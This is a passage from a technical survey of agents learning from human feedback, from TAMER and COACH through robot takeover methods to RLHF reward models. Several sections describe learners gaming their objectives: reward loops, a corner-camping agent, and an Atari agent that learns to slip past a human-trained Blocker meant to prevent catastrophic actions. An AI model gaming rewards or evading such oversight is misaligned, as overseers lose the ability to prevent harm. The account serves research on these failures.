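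Knox and Stone say one advantage of TAMER is that ordinary people can teach whatever behaviour they prefer, but they didn't test this in their experiments. They told every trainer to aim for the highest score and then measured the score. A trainer who preferred neat walls, even at the cost of a few lines, had no reason to teach that. The results show that people can quickly convey an objective that a programmer could have typed in, but not whether TAMER picks up a preference that nobody has written down. That is harder to measure, and Knox and Stone called measuring directly against the trainer's own judgement "impractical to impossible".

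### How far ahead to look

A learner that considers only the next rating needs a good prediction of that rating in every situation on the way to the goal. If it also considered later ratings, it could learn that the goal is worth reaching and find its own route. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone therefore varied the discount factor, which sets how much future reward counts, in tasks that end when the learner reaches a goal. With a high discount factor, they found positive reward cycles, which they call "positive circuits" and attribute to people's habit of giving more praise than blame.

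The problem gets worse as the discount factor rises. Suppose a learner can collect an average of +0.5 per step for as long as it stays out of the goal. Carrying on is then worth

$$\frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 5 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The trainer would have to pay more than that for the final step.

One remedy is to let the task continue after the goal, so that reaching it no longer cuts off the praise. Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, distinguish such continuing tasks from episodic ones, which end. But MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this way of planning ahead requires a model of the environment and special treatment of endings. The remedy's success also depends on how thoroughly the learner plans. In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, Knox and Stone found that mostly positive reward caused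 trouble even in continuing tasks if the learner updated its estimates for nearby states more often than for distant ones, possibly because it finds nearby praise before it has worked out what lies beyond. Large problems usually force a learner to plan in this uneven way, so the remedy may fail where looking ahead would help most.

### Adding human ratings to a programmed score

TAMER learned fast and then stalled, while programs that learned from the score started slowly and kept improving. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) tried to get both advantages. They took a model of a trainer's ratings and used it to help a standard learner that also received the task's own reward, on Mountain Car and on a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They compared four techniques:

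- **Reward shaping** adds the predicted rating to the programmed reward, so the learner maximises $R(s,a) + \beta \hat H(s,a)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the human's influence.
- **Action biasing** leaves the reward alone and adds $\beta \hat H(s,a)$ to the learner's estimate of each action's value only at the moment of choosing.
- **Control sharing** lets the ratings model choose the action some of the time.
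- **Q augmentation** adds the predicted rating both when the learner chooses an action and when it updates its estimates.

Action biasing and control sharing did best on both tasks. Reward shaping, the technique researchers most often suggest, made no significant difference to pole balancing even at its best setting. Reward shaping mixes the trainer's ratings into the learner's estimates of how much reward each action brings. Action biasing and control sharing affect only which actions the learner tries. Its estimates still come from the programmed reward, so a mistaken rating wastes some time but doesn't distort the learner's goal.

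Knox and Stone also let a trainer step in while the learner was already practising. The influence of her ratings grew in situations where she had recently given feedback and faded elsewhere. Even the weakest version earned almost twice the reward of the unaided learner on the pole task. But one of the authors did all the training, and three runs per version were too few for statistical significance.

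In all these experiments, the programmed reward alone defines success, and the human's ratings only help the learner earn it. As the ratings' influence fades, the learner is left to pursue the programmed reward. Suppose the table-clearing robot is rewarded for every object it removes, and its owner scolds it for picking up her tax form. Her scolding might save the form for a few evenings, but the robot would eventually go back to removing it.

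### Policy shaping: praise as evidence

A learner that combines two sources needs to know how much to trust each, and Knox and Stone set $\beta$ by trying out values. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, replaced it with a probability. Their method, which they call Advise, takes "right" and "wrong" as labels on actions and never turns them into reward. Let $C$ be the probability that a label from this teacher is correct, and $d$ the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is a good one is then

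$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{d}}{C^{d} + (1-C)^{d}}$$

Before the teacher gives any labels, $d = 0$ and the probability is one half. With $C = 0.8$, each "right" multiplies the odds by $0.8/0.2 = 4$, so a surplus of three makes them 64 to 1, a probability of about 0.985. If the teacher is right only 55% of the time, the same surplus gives about 0.65. With $C = 0.5$, the labels carry no information and the probability stays at one half.

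To choose an action, the learner multiplies the probabilities from the labels by those from its own experience with the game's score. Griffith and colleagues also assume in their experiments that only one action in each situation is right, so praise for one counts against all the others. Suppose Pac-Man can go left or right, and its own experience gives right a probability of 0.7 and left 0.3. If a teacher with $C = 0.8$ has praised left three times and given no feedback on right, the labels make left 64 times as likely as right, and Pac-Man goes left with a probability of about 0.96.

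That figure is reliable only if the teacher's errors are independent. A teacher who has misunderstood the game will make the same mistake each time, and the formula will count those repeated mistakes as three separate pieces of evidence.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated teacher so they could control how often it gave feedback and how often it was right. On a scale where 0 is a learner without a teacher and 1 is the maximum possible gain, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man when the teacher always gave feedback and was always right, compared with 0.58 for the best of three rival techniques. When the teacher gave feedback half the time and was right 80% of the time, action biasing did better in Pac-Man (0.25 against 0.13) and Advise did better in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09). Reward shaping again produced loops. When feedback was sparse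 or unreliable, Pac-Man could move back and forth between two neighbouring squares until the ghost came near.

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 volunteers, who taught better than a simulated teacher although the researchers had expected them to do worse. The volunteers judged recorded games on two boards, and a learner then used their judgements while it played 1,000 games. It averaged 462 points on one board and 413 on the other, compared with 444 and 372 with the simulated teacher and 426 and 354 with no teacher. The simulated teacher marked every departure from a single winning strategy as wrong, while the volunteers recognised that there are several good ways to play.

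The volunteers stayed silent about 30% of the time. Treating their silence as approval improved the learner's scores, even when the researchers had told them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. People may mean approval when they stay silent, but Cederborg and colleagues found that the improvement could also have come from the quality of the recorded moves. These were better than random ones, so marking them all "good" would have helped the learner even without any feedback. Treating silence as approval could do harm if the recorded play were bad.

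### COACH: feedback relative to current behaviour

In both TAMER and policy shaping, a given action deserves the same rating whenever it occurs. People don't rate that way, as the experiment with bad, alright and good dogs showed, and MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH to take this into account. It interprets feedback as an estimate of the advantage function:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

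$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return the learner can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return it can expect if it follows $\pi$ from $s$ onward. The advantage is the difference between the two, or how much the learner gains by choosing $a$ instead of following its policy. Suppose a shortcut across the flowerbed is worth 2, a detour is worth 6 and the best path is worth 8. For a dog that always takes the shortcut, the detour has an advantage of +4. Once the dog always takes the detour, its advantage is 0, and once the dog has mastered the best path, it is −2. The teacher can therefore praise the detour at first, give no feedback when it becomes a habit, and scold the dog for it after the dog has learned the best path, without contradicting herself.

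COACH uses each signal $f$ to change the policy directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

The adjustable numbers $\theta$ determine the policy, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction in which to change them to make action $a$ more likely. Praise moves them in that direction, and scolding moves them the opposite way. Dividing by the action's current probability compensates for the teacher seeing rare actions less often. MacGlashan and colleagues show that if feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy settles at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. But a real teacher can't see the learner's policy and has to guess it from behaviour.

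COACH learned five behaviours on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer, one of the paper's co-authors, taught each behaviour in under two minutes with a games controller. To teach the robot to drive to a cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder and rewarded the whole approach. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at this one and at driving back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.

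MacGlashan and colleagues also constructed a case where TAMER reliably unlearned a behaviour. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer used a rapid burst of rewards to teach it to stay, then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed, but it drove off after the trainer gave it a single reward.

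To see why, suppose the burst had taught TAMER to predict a rating of 5 for staying and 3 for driving. The trainer means a single reward of 1 as praise, but TAMER treats it as evidence that 5 was too high. It lowers its prediction for staying, and once that falls below 3, the robot moves. COACH avoids this because any positive signal makes the action more likely. The designers of a competing algorithm chose this case to expose TAMER's weakness, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem would arise. But enough trainers give fainter praise as the learner improves to make the problem serious.

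### Learning from the screen

The early learners relied on a programmer to pick out what mattered, such as holes in Tetris. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) predicted ratings with a neural network whose only input was the screen of the Atari game Bowling. To limit the human feedback needed, they first trained part of the network, without human help, to compress the 51,200 numbers in two consecutive images into 100. They also stored every feedback signal and reused it many times.

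Nine people each trained a player for 15 minutes, giving it about 1,000 feedback signals. The players' average score passed their trainers' after seven minutes and a professional games tester's by the end. Six of the nine players bowled better than their own trainers. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images. Deep reinforcement-learning programs of the time scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270 after days of practice, probably because the game awards points so rarely, whereas a trainer can respond as soon as the ball starts to curve the wrong way.

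Warnell and colleagues describe this as a route to superhuman performance. The trainers' own scores are a weak benchmark for that, because each trainer played only two games. The experiment does support the more modest idea that people can teach a skill they don't have if they can recognise it, as they can in Bowling, where they see the pins fall.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, did the same for COACH in the block-building game Minecraft. Two of the authors taught the agent two tasks in 10 to 15 minutes each, with fewer than 100 signals and the game running at a fifth of its normal speed. The paper leaves open whether people who don't know the algorithm could do as well. In their own comparison, their method did better than Deep TAMER, which needed many signals before its behaviour changed and in some runs forgot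 what it had learned and never recovered.

One of the tasks was to walk clockwise around the edge of a room repeatedly. Unlike Tetris or Bowling, this task has no natural score. Arumugam and colleagues note that if a programmer rewarded the learner for each corner and penalised it for crossing the middle, it would stand in one corner to collect the reward. They measured success by tracking the learner's distance from the centre of the room and its angle around that centre. Deep COACH learned to circle the room, though it occasionally cut across the middle. This result is better evidence than a high score would be that live feedback can convey something a simple reward function misses, but the trainers knew exactly what they wanted before they began.

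### Repairing a wrong reward function

Programmers often write a flawed reward function, like the one for the corners, and discover the flaw only when they see the result. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called ITERS for correcting such flaws. The learner trains for a while on the flawed reward, and the user then watches its highest-scoring attempts. She marks any stretch of behaviour she dislikes and indicates what is wrong with it. The program makes thousands of variations that keep the offending part and randomise the rest. A neural network learns from these to recognise the behaviour, and the reward in the next round includes a penalty for it. The penalty grows each time the user marks the same behaviour again.

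In one test, a learner in a small grid lost a point for every step forward but none for turning, so it turned on the spot and never reached its goal. In the second, a car changed lanes too often. In the third, a shop's stock manager ordered deliveries too often because the reward left out their cost. With a suitable penalty strength, ITERS brought all three close to the behaviour of a learner trained on the correct reward. ITERS needed an average of 3 marked stretches in the grid, 4.34 in the shop and 123.33 on the road.

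In these tests a program, not a person, marked the unwanted behaviour without mistakes and supplied the explanations. Gajcin and colleagues leave a study with real users to future work. They attribute the high number for the car to the greater complexity of driving, but the explanations also differed. For the car, the program pointed only to its sideways position, while for the shop it supplied the rule "more than five orders in a week". Someone who can state the fault that precisely could have added it to the reward function.

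## Correcting robots and prostheses while they act

Unlike a game-playing program, a robot can cause physical damage before anyone corrects it, for example by dropping a tray of glasses. People who train robots therefore often step in while the machine is moving, by taking over the controls, blocking an action or pushing the arm aside. The robot can use the timing of these corrections as a clue to where things started to go wrong.

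### Why copying breaks down

Robot training often starts with recordings of a person steering the robot through the task a few dozen times. The robot learns from these to predict what the person would do in each situation. But a skilled person rarely makes mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. If the robot drifts two centimetres to the left, it may reach a position that no recording covers. Its prediction there is likely to be worse, and the next error takes it further from the recorded positions.

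Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the robot's choice differs from the expert's with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert encounters. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, $\pi^*$ the expert's policy and $\hat\pi$ the robot's, then

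$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Over $T$ steps with an error rate of $\epsilon$, the robot makes about $T\epsilon$ errors on average, and in the worst case a single error spoils every remaining step. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the extra loss can reach 10 over 100 steps and 40 over 200. Errors do less damage in most tasks, but in some the loss does grow with the square of the number of steps.

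Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples. The robot acts on its current policy, and the expert states what she would have done in each situation it reached. The robot adds her answers to all the earlier data, retrains and tries again. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

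Here $u$ is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any policy available to the learner achieves on the situations from all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with the length of the task. With $u = 5$ and the same error rate as before, the main term for 100 steps is 0.5 instead of 10.

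The improvement depends on the expert being able to recover. If one slip sends the robot over a ledge, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with the square of the length. The learner must also be capable of imitating the expert well in the new situations, or $\epsilon_N$ will be large. Its training algorithm must be "no-regret", which means that its average performance over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. And the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. (How rarely a person can get away with correcting a learner is a matter for the theory of continuing interaction.)

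Ross and his co-authors tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, with a human driver as the expert. A learner that only copied the driver did not improve with more recorded laps, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the learner that only copied often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before it reached them, so its examples never showed Mario standing next to one.

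The bound holds for every way of assigning costs to actions within the stated range. DAgger can therefore serve a teacher's objective without estimating it, as long as she acts on it well. But because the learner has no estimate of the objective, it has nothing to guide it when it meets a tax form that never came up in any round.

### The moment of takeover

In DAgger, an expert has to name the right action for a robot she isn't steering, which is awkward when the robot is moving fast. In a later variant called HG-DAgger, she watches and takes the controls whenever she dislikes what the robot is doing. The robot learns to copy her actions, so what it learns is only as good as her steering. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copies her will learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it should have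 learned to avoid getting so close.

One method treats a human takeover as evaluative feedback. The step just before a takeover earns a reward of −1, and every other step earns 0. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to avoid situations where people intervene. The person has to recognise when the robot is in trouble but doesn't have to be skilled at recovering from it.

In one simulation, a two-legged walker learned from an artificial teacher whose own walking scored about 20 on a scale where a good reference policy scores 100. The walker reached 103 with RLIF and 12 with HG-DAgger. When the same teacher intervened at random moments, RLIF scored only 19, so most of the useful information was in the timing. But the researchers had given the teacher a separate way of judging when the walker was going wrong, which was much better than its own walking would suggest, and RLIF's results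 got worse as they degraded that judgement. The simulation shows that good judgement can make up for clumsy control, though whether people have such judgement depends on the task.

Luo and colleagues also had an experienced user supervise a real robot arm. After 20 minutes, it could fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5-millimetre tolerance at a success rate of 100%. After seven rounds of practice, it could unfold a cloth at a success rate of 95%. But this kind of learner treats the absence of a correction as approval, so it receives no penalty for scratching the table if the supervisor doesn't notice.

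### HIL-SERL

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined takeovers with demonstrations and a reward for finishing the task. Their system, HIL-SERL, learns each task separately. An operator first spends about five minutes steering the robot to collect roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier learns from camera images to distinguish the two, then supplies a reward of 1 when it judges the task complete and 0 otherwise. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. After that, the robot practises while the operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to go wrong.

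The learner keeps one store of demonstrations and one of practice, and draws half of its training examples from each. The operator's corrections go into both stores, while the robot's own actions go only into the practice store, which gives the corrections extra weight. The robot doesn't have to copy the corrections, because it uses them to estimate which actions lead to success and can find better ones. The researchers advise against repeatedly taking over for a long stretch and finishing the task, because the learner then overestimates how promising its position was before the operator took over.

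They compared HIL-SERL with robots that learned by imitation. These are some of the results, each from 100 trials:

| Task | HIL-SERL training (hours) | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
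| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% |

Across all the individual tasks, imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time. The HIL-SERL robots were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6. For most tasks, the imitators used HG-DAgger, with the same number of practice runs and a similar number of takeovers. Taking over is impractical in the Jenga task and when flipping an object in a pan, so there the imitators copied recordings instead. Without those two tasks, imitation averages about 54%, so they don't account for the gap in success rates.

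To measure what the human contributed, the researchers removed her help from three tasks. Without demonstrations or takeovers, the robot never succeeded at any of them. With 200 demonstrations, ten times the usual number, but no takeovers, it succeeded every time at flipping the object, 48% of the time at inserting the memory card and never at fitting the dashboard panel. The last two tasks need constant small adjustments, and the extra demonstrations couldn't replace takeovers there. In the tasks where the paper plots takeovers, they became shorter and rarer during training and eventually stopped.

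### Corrections for general-purpose robots

HIL-SERL learns each task almost from scratch. Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 instead starts from a vision-language-action model, a large neural network, already trained on many robots and tasks, that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Errors still compound in these models. According to *Training in Deployment* (2026), the parts of a task that need precision can be hard to improve even with many more demonstrations.

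*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trained one such model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then had it practise. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and on some attempts an expert also takes over to correct mistakes. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The training program uses these predictions to mark each action as better or worse than a threshold, and the robot learns to produce either kind on request. When deployed, the robot is always asked for the better kind. The program automatically marks every human correction as "better", on the assumption that experts always correct well.

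Practice more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping, and others assembled boxes for real use in a factory.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from corrections. For box assembly, each round of practice combined 600 unaided attempts with 360 in which an expert could take over, and after two rounds the robots completed twice as many boxes per hour. But in an experiment on folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds without corrections raised output by 50%. Amin and colleagues regard takeovers as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. They note that taking over disrupts the robot's work, that even experts do it inconsistently, and that it can't improve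 subtler qualities such as speed.

Later systems spread the practice over many robots. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 two-armed robots share one policy, which learned from the robots' unaided attempts and occasional human takeovers. It averaged 95% success on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea. The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) received no corrective actions during practice, only outcome labels for each attempt and help resetting the scene. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a program that decides when to interrupt the robot and what to do instead, with a human as a safety backstop. In these systems, humans are giving up the job of showing robots how to move, but they still decide what counts as success.

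### What a high success rate measures

A robot that inserts a memory card correctly in all 100 trials has learned a policy that works on that workbench. As with the table-clearing robot, its behaviour fits several objectives, such as "insert the card", "insert the card without scratching the board" and "make the camera image look like one of an inserted card". The last is closest to what HIL-SERL rewarded, and 100 successes can't rule it out if nothing on the bench makes the image misleading.

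Some tests in the HIL-SERL paper go beyond the success rate. The researchers moved the motherboard during insertion and forced the grippers open halfway through other tasks, and the robots adjusted or picked the part up again. This is good evidence of a robust skill, although the goal did not change. The assembled computer also started up, so the robot had not ruined the delicate components, something the classifiers did not check. Luo and colleagues did not test their robots in unstructured surroundings, where a wrong objective would be more likely to show.

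Physical Intelligence's laundry tests illustrate how much depends on the label. From one awkward starting position, the robot often folded a T-shirt incorrectly, for example with the collar facing down. The researchers counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up, and after two rounds of 600 attempts the robot met this standard 97% of the time, without any corrections. Outcome labels can therefore convey a detail of the objective very effectively, but only if the labellers have thought of it, and they may never consider whether the robot should fold a shirt that is still wet.

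### Blocking catastrophic actions

Some mistakes are unacceptable even once during training, but a learner that works by trial and error normally has to try an action to find out that it is bad. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a human could prevent such mistakes by blocking actions. A human watched a program play an Atari game at reduced speed for about four hours. Whenever the program was about to take an action the researchers had defined as catastrophic, the human substituted a safe one and gave the program a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over the blocking for the rest of training.

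In Pong, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it meant shooting the player's own defensive barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the programs still learned to play well. Without oversight, they caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on other learning programs, including one that Saunders and colleagues had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

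The Blocker had to stay on permanently. When the researchers penalised catastrophes without blocking them, the programs never stopped causing them. In Pong, this happened because the program kept forgetting to avoid the zone. Once it had learned to stay out, it no longer got examples of the penalty, and it eventually entered the zone again.

In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, blocking only partly worked. A loophole in the game lets a player earn more points by dying at the right time and repeating the first level than by playing the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the program learned to wait for the Coyote in the top right corner of the screen, which probably looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data. Deaths then rose almost to the level of a program with no oversight. Saunders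 and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 with no oversight.

Blocking had changed which actions reached the game, but dying still earned a higher score, so with continued training the agent was in effect searching for fatal actions that the Blocker would miss. The scheme works best when the learner has little to gain from the forbidden action, as in Pong.

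The researchers also estimated how much human time the scheme requires:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

$N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, $\rho$ is the number of situations the human must watch to see one of them, and $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time she spends on each situation. For Pong, the figures were 120 examples, 166 situations per example and 0.8 seconds per situation, or about 4.4 hours in total. Training a Blocker takes longer when the learner is already safer, because catastrophic examples are rarer. A program that already avoided the zone most of the time would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 situations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days of watching.

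A person could still prevent every catastrophe in these tests at the last moment. A human overseer cannot block a mistake whose consequences appear only hundreds of steps later, unless she understands the task well enough to foresee them.

### Learning an objective from a push

The methods described so far use corrections to improve a policy, whereas Jeon and colleagues' robot treats a push as evidence about the objective. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) developed an earlier version of this idea in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*. Robots have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. They give way and then return to the original plan, so the person has to push again the next time.

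Their robot scores a path by a few features, such as its height above the table and its distance from a laptop, and gives each feature a weight. After a push, it bends the rest of its planned path to fit and changes the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\bigl(\Phi(\text{bent path}) - \Phi(\text{planned path})\bigr)$$

$\Phi$ lists the features of a path, $\theta$ lists their weights and $\alpha$ is a step size. If someone's push lowers the arm's average height from 30 centimetres to 20 without changing its distance from the laptop, the weight on height falls by $10\alpha$ and the weight on distance stays the same. The robot then plans a path with the new weights and stays low without further pushing. In a user study, a robot that learned this way took less effort to correct and performed its tasks better than one that only gave way when pushed.

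### When the robot has no way to represent the objective

The update depends on the list of features. Suppose the table-clearing robot knows only about height and the laptop, and its owner pushes the arm sideways to keep it off her tax form. If her push happens to move the arm closer to the laptop, the robot will infer that she wants it there. It misreads her accurate correction because no combination of its weights means "leave papers alone". Tracking its uncertainty wouldn't help, because every objective it can consider leaves out the papers.

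In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had the robot estimate how well it could explain a correction before learning from it. Their estimate is a version of $\beta$, the number that sets how reliably a teacher picks the better option. The robot compares the actual push with the gentlest one that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the two are similar, the push was probably about those features, and the robot learns from it as usual. If the person pushed much harder than that, $\beta$ is low and the robot barely changes its weights.

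They tested the method on a seven-joint arm, using both demonstrations and pushes. The method reduced the unintended changes that followed corrections about missing features, and the robot could still learn from corrections about features it knew.

The remedy stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the owner will still have to push the arm away from her papers every evening until somebody gives the robot a way to represent paper. The robot also can't tell from a low $\beta$ whether a push was a clumsy attempt to correct the arm's height or a precise attempt to keep it away from the papers. If a preference about the laptop would require exactly the same push, the robot will confidently learn the wrong preference. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, still list as an open problem how to recognise when a machine's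 representation can't express what a person is teaching. They add that feedback may concern one action, a mistaken guess about the goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help, and that a learner shouldn't treat these alike.

### Prosthetic arms and communicative capital

Unlike a factory robot's operator, who leaves it at the end of a shift, someone with a prosthetic arm may wear and correct it all day for years. Advanced arms can have more than 20 independent movements, far more than a user can command separately through the few muscle signals that a conventional controller picks up. The controller must therefore infer much of what the user wants the arm to do. The user also gives feedback with the same body that controls the arm, a difficulty that Mathewson and Pilarski's participants reported.

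Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues (2017), in *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents*, argue that it is useful to treat a prosthetic arm as an agent with its own goals. They describe several levels of sophistication. A conventional arm translates muscle signals into movements by a fixed rule. A more advanced arm adjusts the rule with experience, and an even more advanced one pursues a goal, such as its user's approval. The user or the arm may also take into account that the other is adapting or has goals. For example, a user who knows that her arm is learning to recognise her muscle patterns may produce them more deliberately.

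In this way the two build up communicative capital, which Pilarski and colleagues define as a set of communication resources that develop through continuing interaction. A slight tensing of the forearm might have no effect on a new arm, but after months of use it could come to signal "the usual grip for a cup". The idea is a hypothesis about how to design prostheses, and Pilarski and colleagues describe further work needed to test it.

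If they are right, a teacher model that fits in the first week may be wrong a year later, because the user has changed her signals to suit the arm. Her approval also becomes harder to interpret. Pilarski and colleagues suggest approval as an immediate goal for the arm, and expect the arm's behaviour to align with the user's goals over time. But a user who has learned to twist her shoulder to compensate for a poor grip may approve of the result every time. The arm could then continue to earn her approval without learning that she would rather keep her shoulder still.

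## Language models trained on human judgements

A language model in training writes far more text than any team of people could read, so its developers ask people to judge a small sample, usually by comparing two replies to the same request. They then train a reward model to predict how people would judge the rest, and use its predictions to train the language model. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn programs that merely continued a text into assistants that do what their users ask.

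### From comparisons to a reward model

The reward model is a neural network that gives every reply $y$ a number $r(y)$. To learn from people's choices, it needs a formula that turns those numbers into predicted choices. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

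Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a person prefers reply $A$ to reply $B$. The equation is Jeon and colleagues' formula for a teacher with two options and $\beta = 1$. If $A$ scores one point higher than $B$, the formula predicts that people will choose $A$ 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a three-point lead gives 95%.

Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

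$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose $A$ and 1.31 if she chose $B$, so an unexpected choice changes the network more.

The predictions depend only on the difference between the replies' scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. A comparison therefore shows which reply is better but not whether either is good. For example, a person can pick the recipe with clearer instructions even if both recipes would poison her guests.

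### Training a policy against the reward model

The policy is the language model itself. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning program adjusts the policy to score higher. But the reward model may be badly wrong about text unlike anything in the comparisons. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \right]$$

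In this formula, $x$ is the request, $\pi$ is the policy being trained and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the teacher's reliability. If training has made a reply 20 times as likely as before, the logarithm is about 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the reply loses 0.3 points.

The best possible policy under this objective multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. With $\beta = 1$, a reply that scores one point more than another becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to it. With $\beta = 0.1$ it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, so small errors in the reward model can decide almost everything the policy writes. (Later experiments measure how far a policy can chase a reward model's score before the true objective suffers.)

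### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that this approach could work with large neural networks before anyone applied it to chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games. A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, rated them equally good, or said she couldn't compare them. People found it easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

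The learner kept practising and the reward model kept updating while the answers came in. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This assumption lowers the predicted agreement at a reward gap of 5 from more than 99% to about 94%, which makes the reward model less sensitive to an accidental answer.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested how much human comparisons can convey by hiding each task's real score from the learner. It also removed the signal that an attempt had ended, because cutting off a robot whenever it falls over hints that it should stay upright. With 700 comparisons, the learner nearly matched programs trained on the real score in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed in seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, the learner beat a standard program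 trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q\*bert it never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

In the best-known result, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by judging 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. Nobody had written a reward function for a backflip, and nobody could have demonstrated one with that body. The evidence of success is a video in which anyone can recognise a backflip, rather than a measurement.

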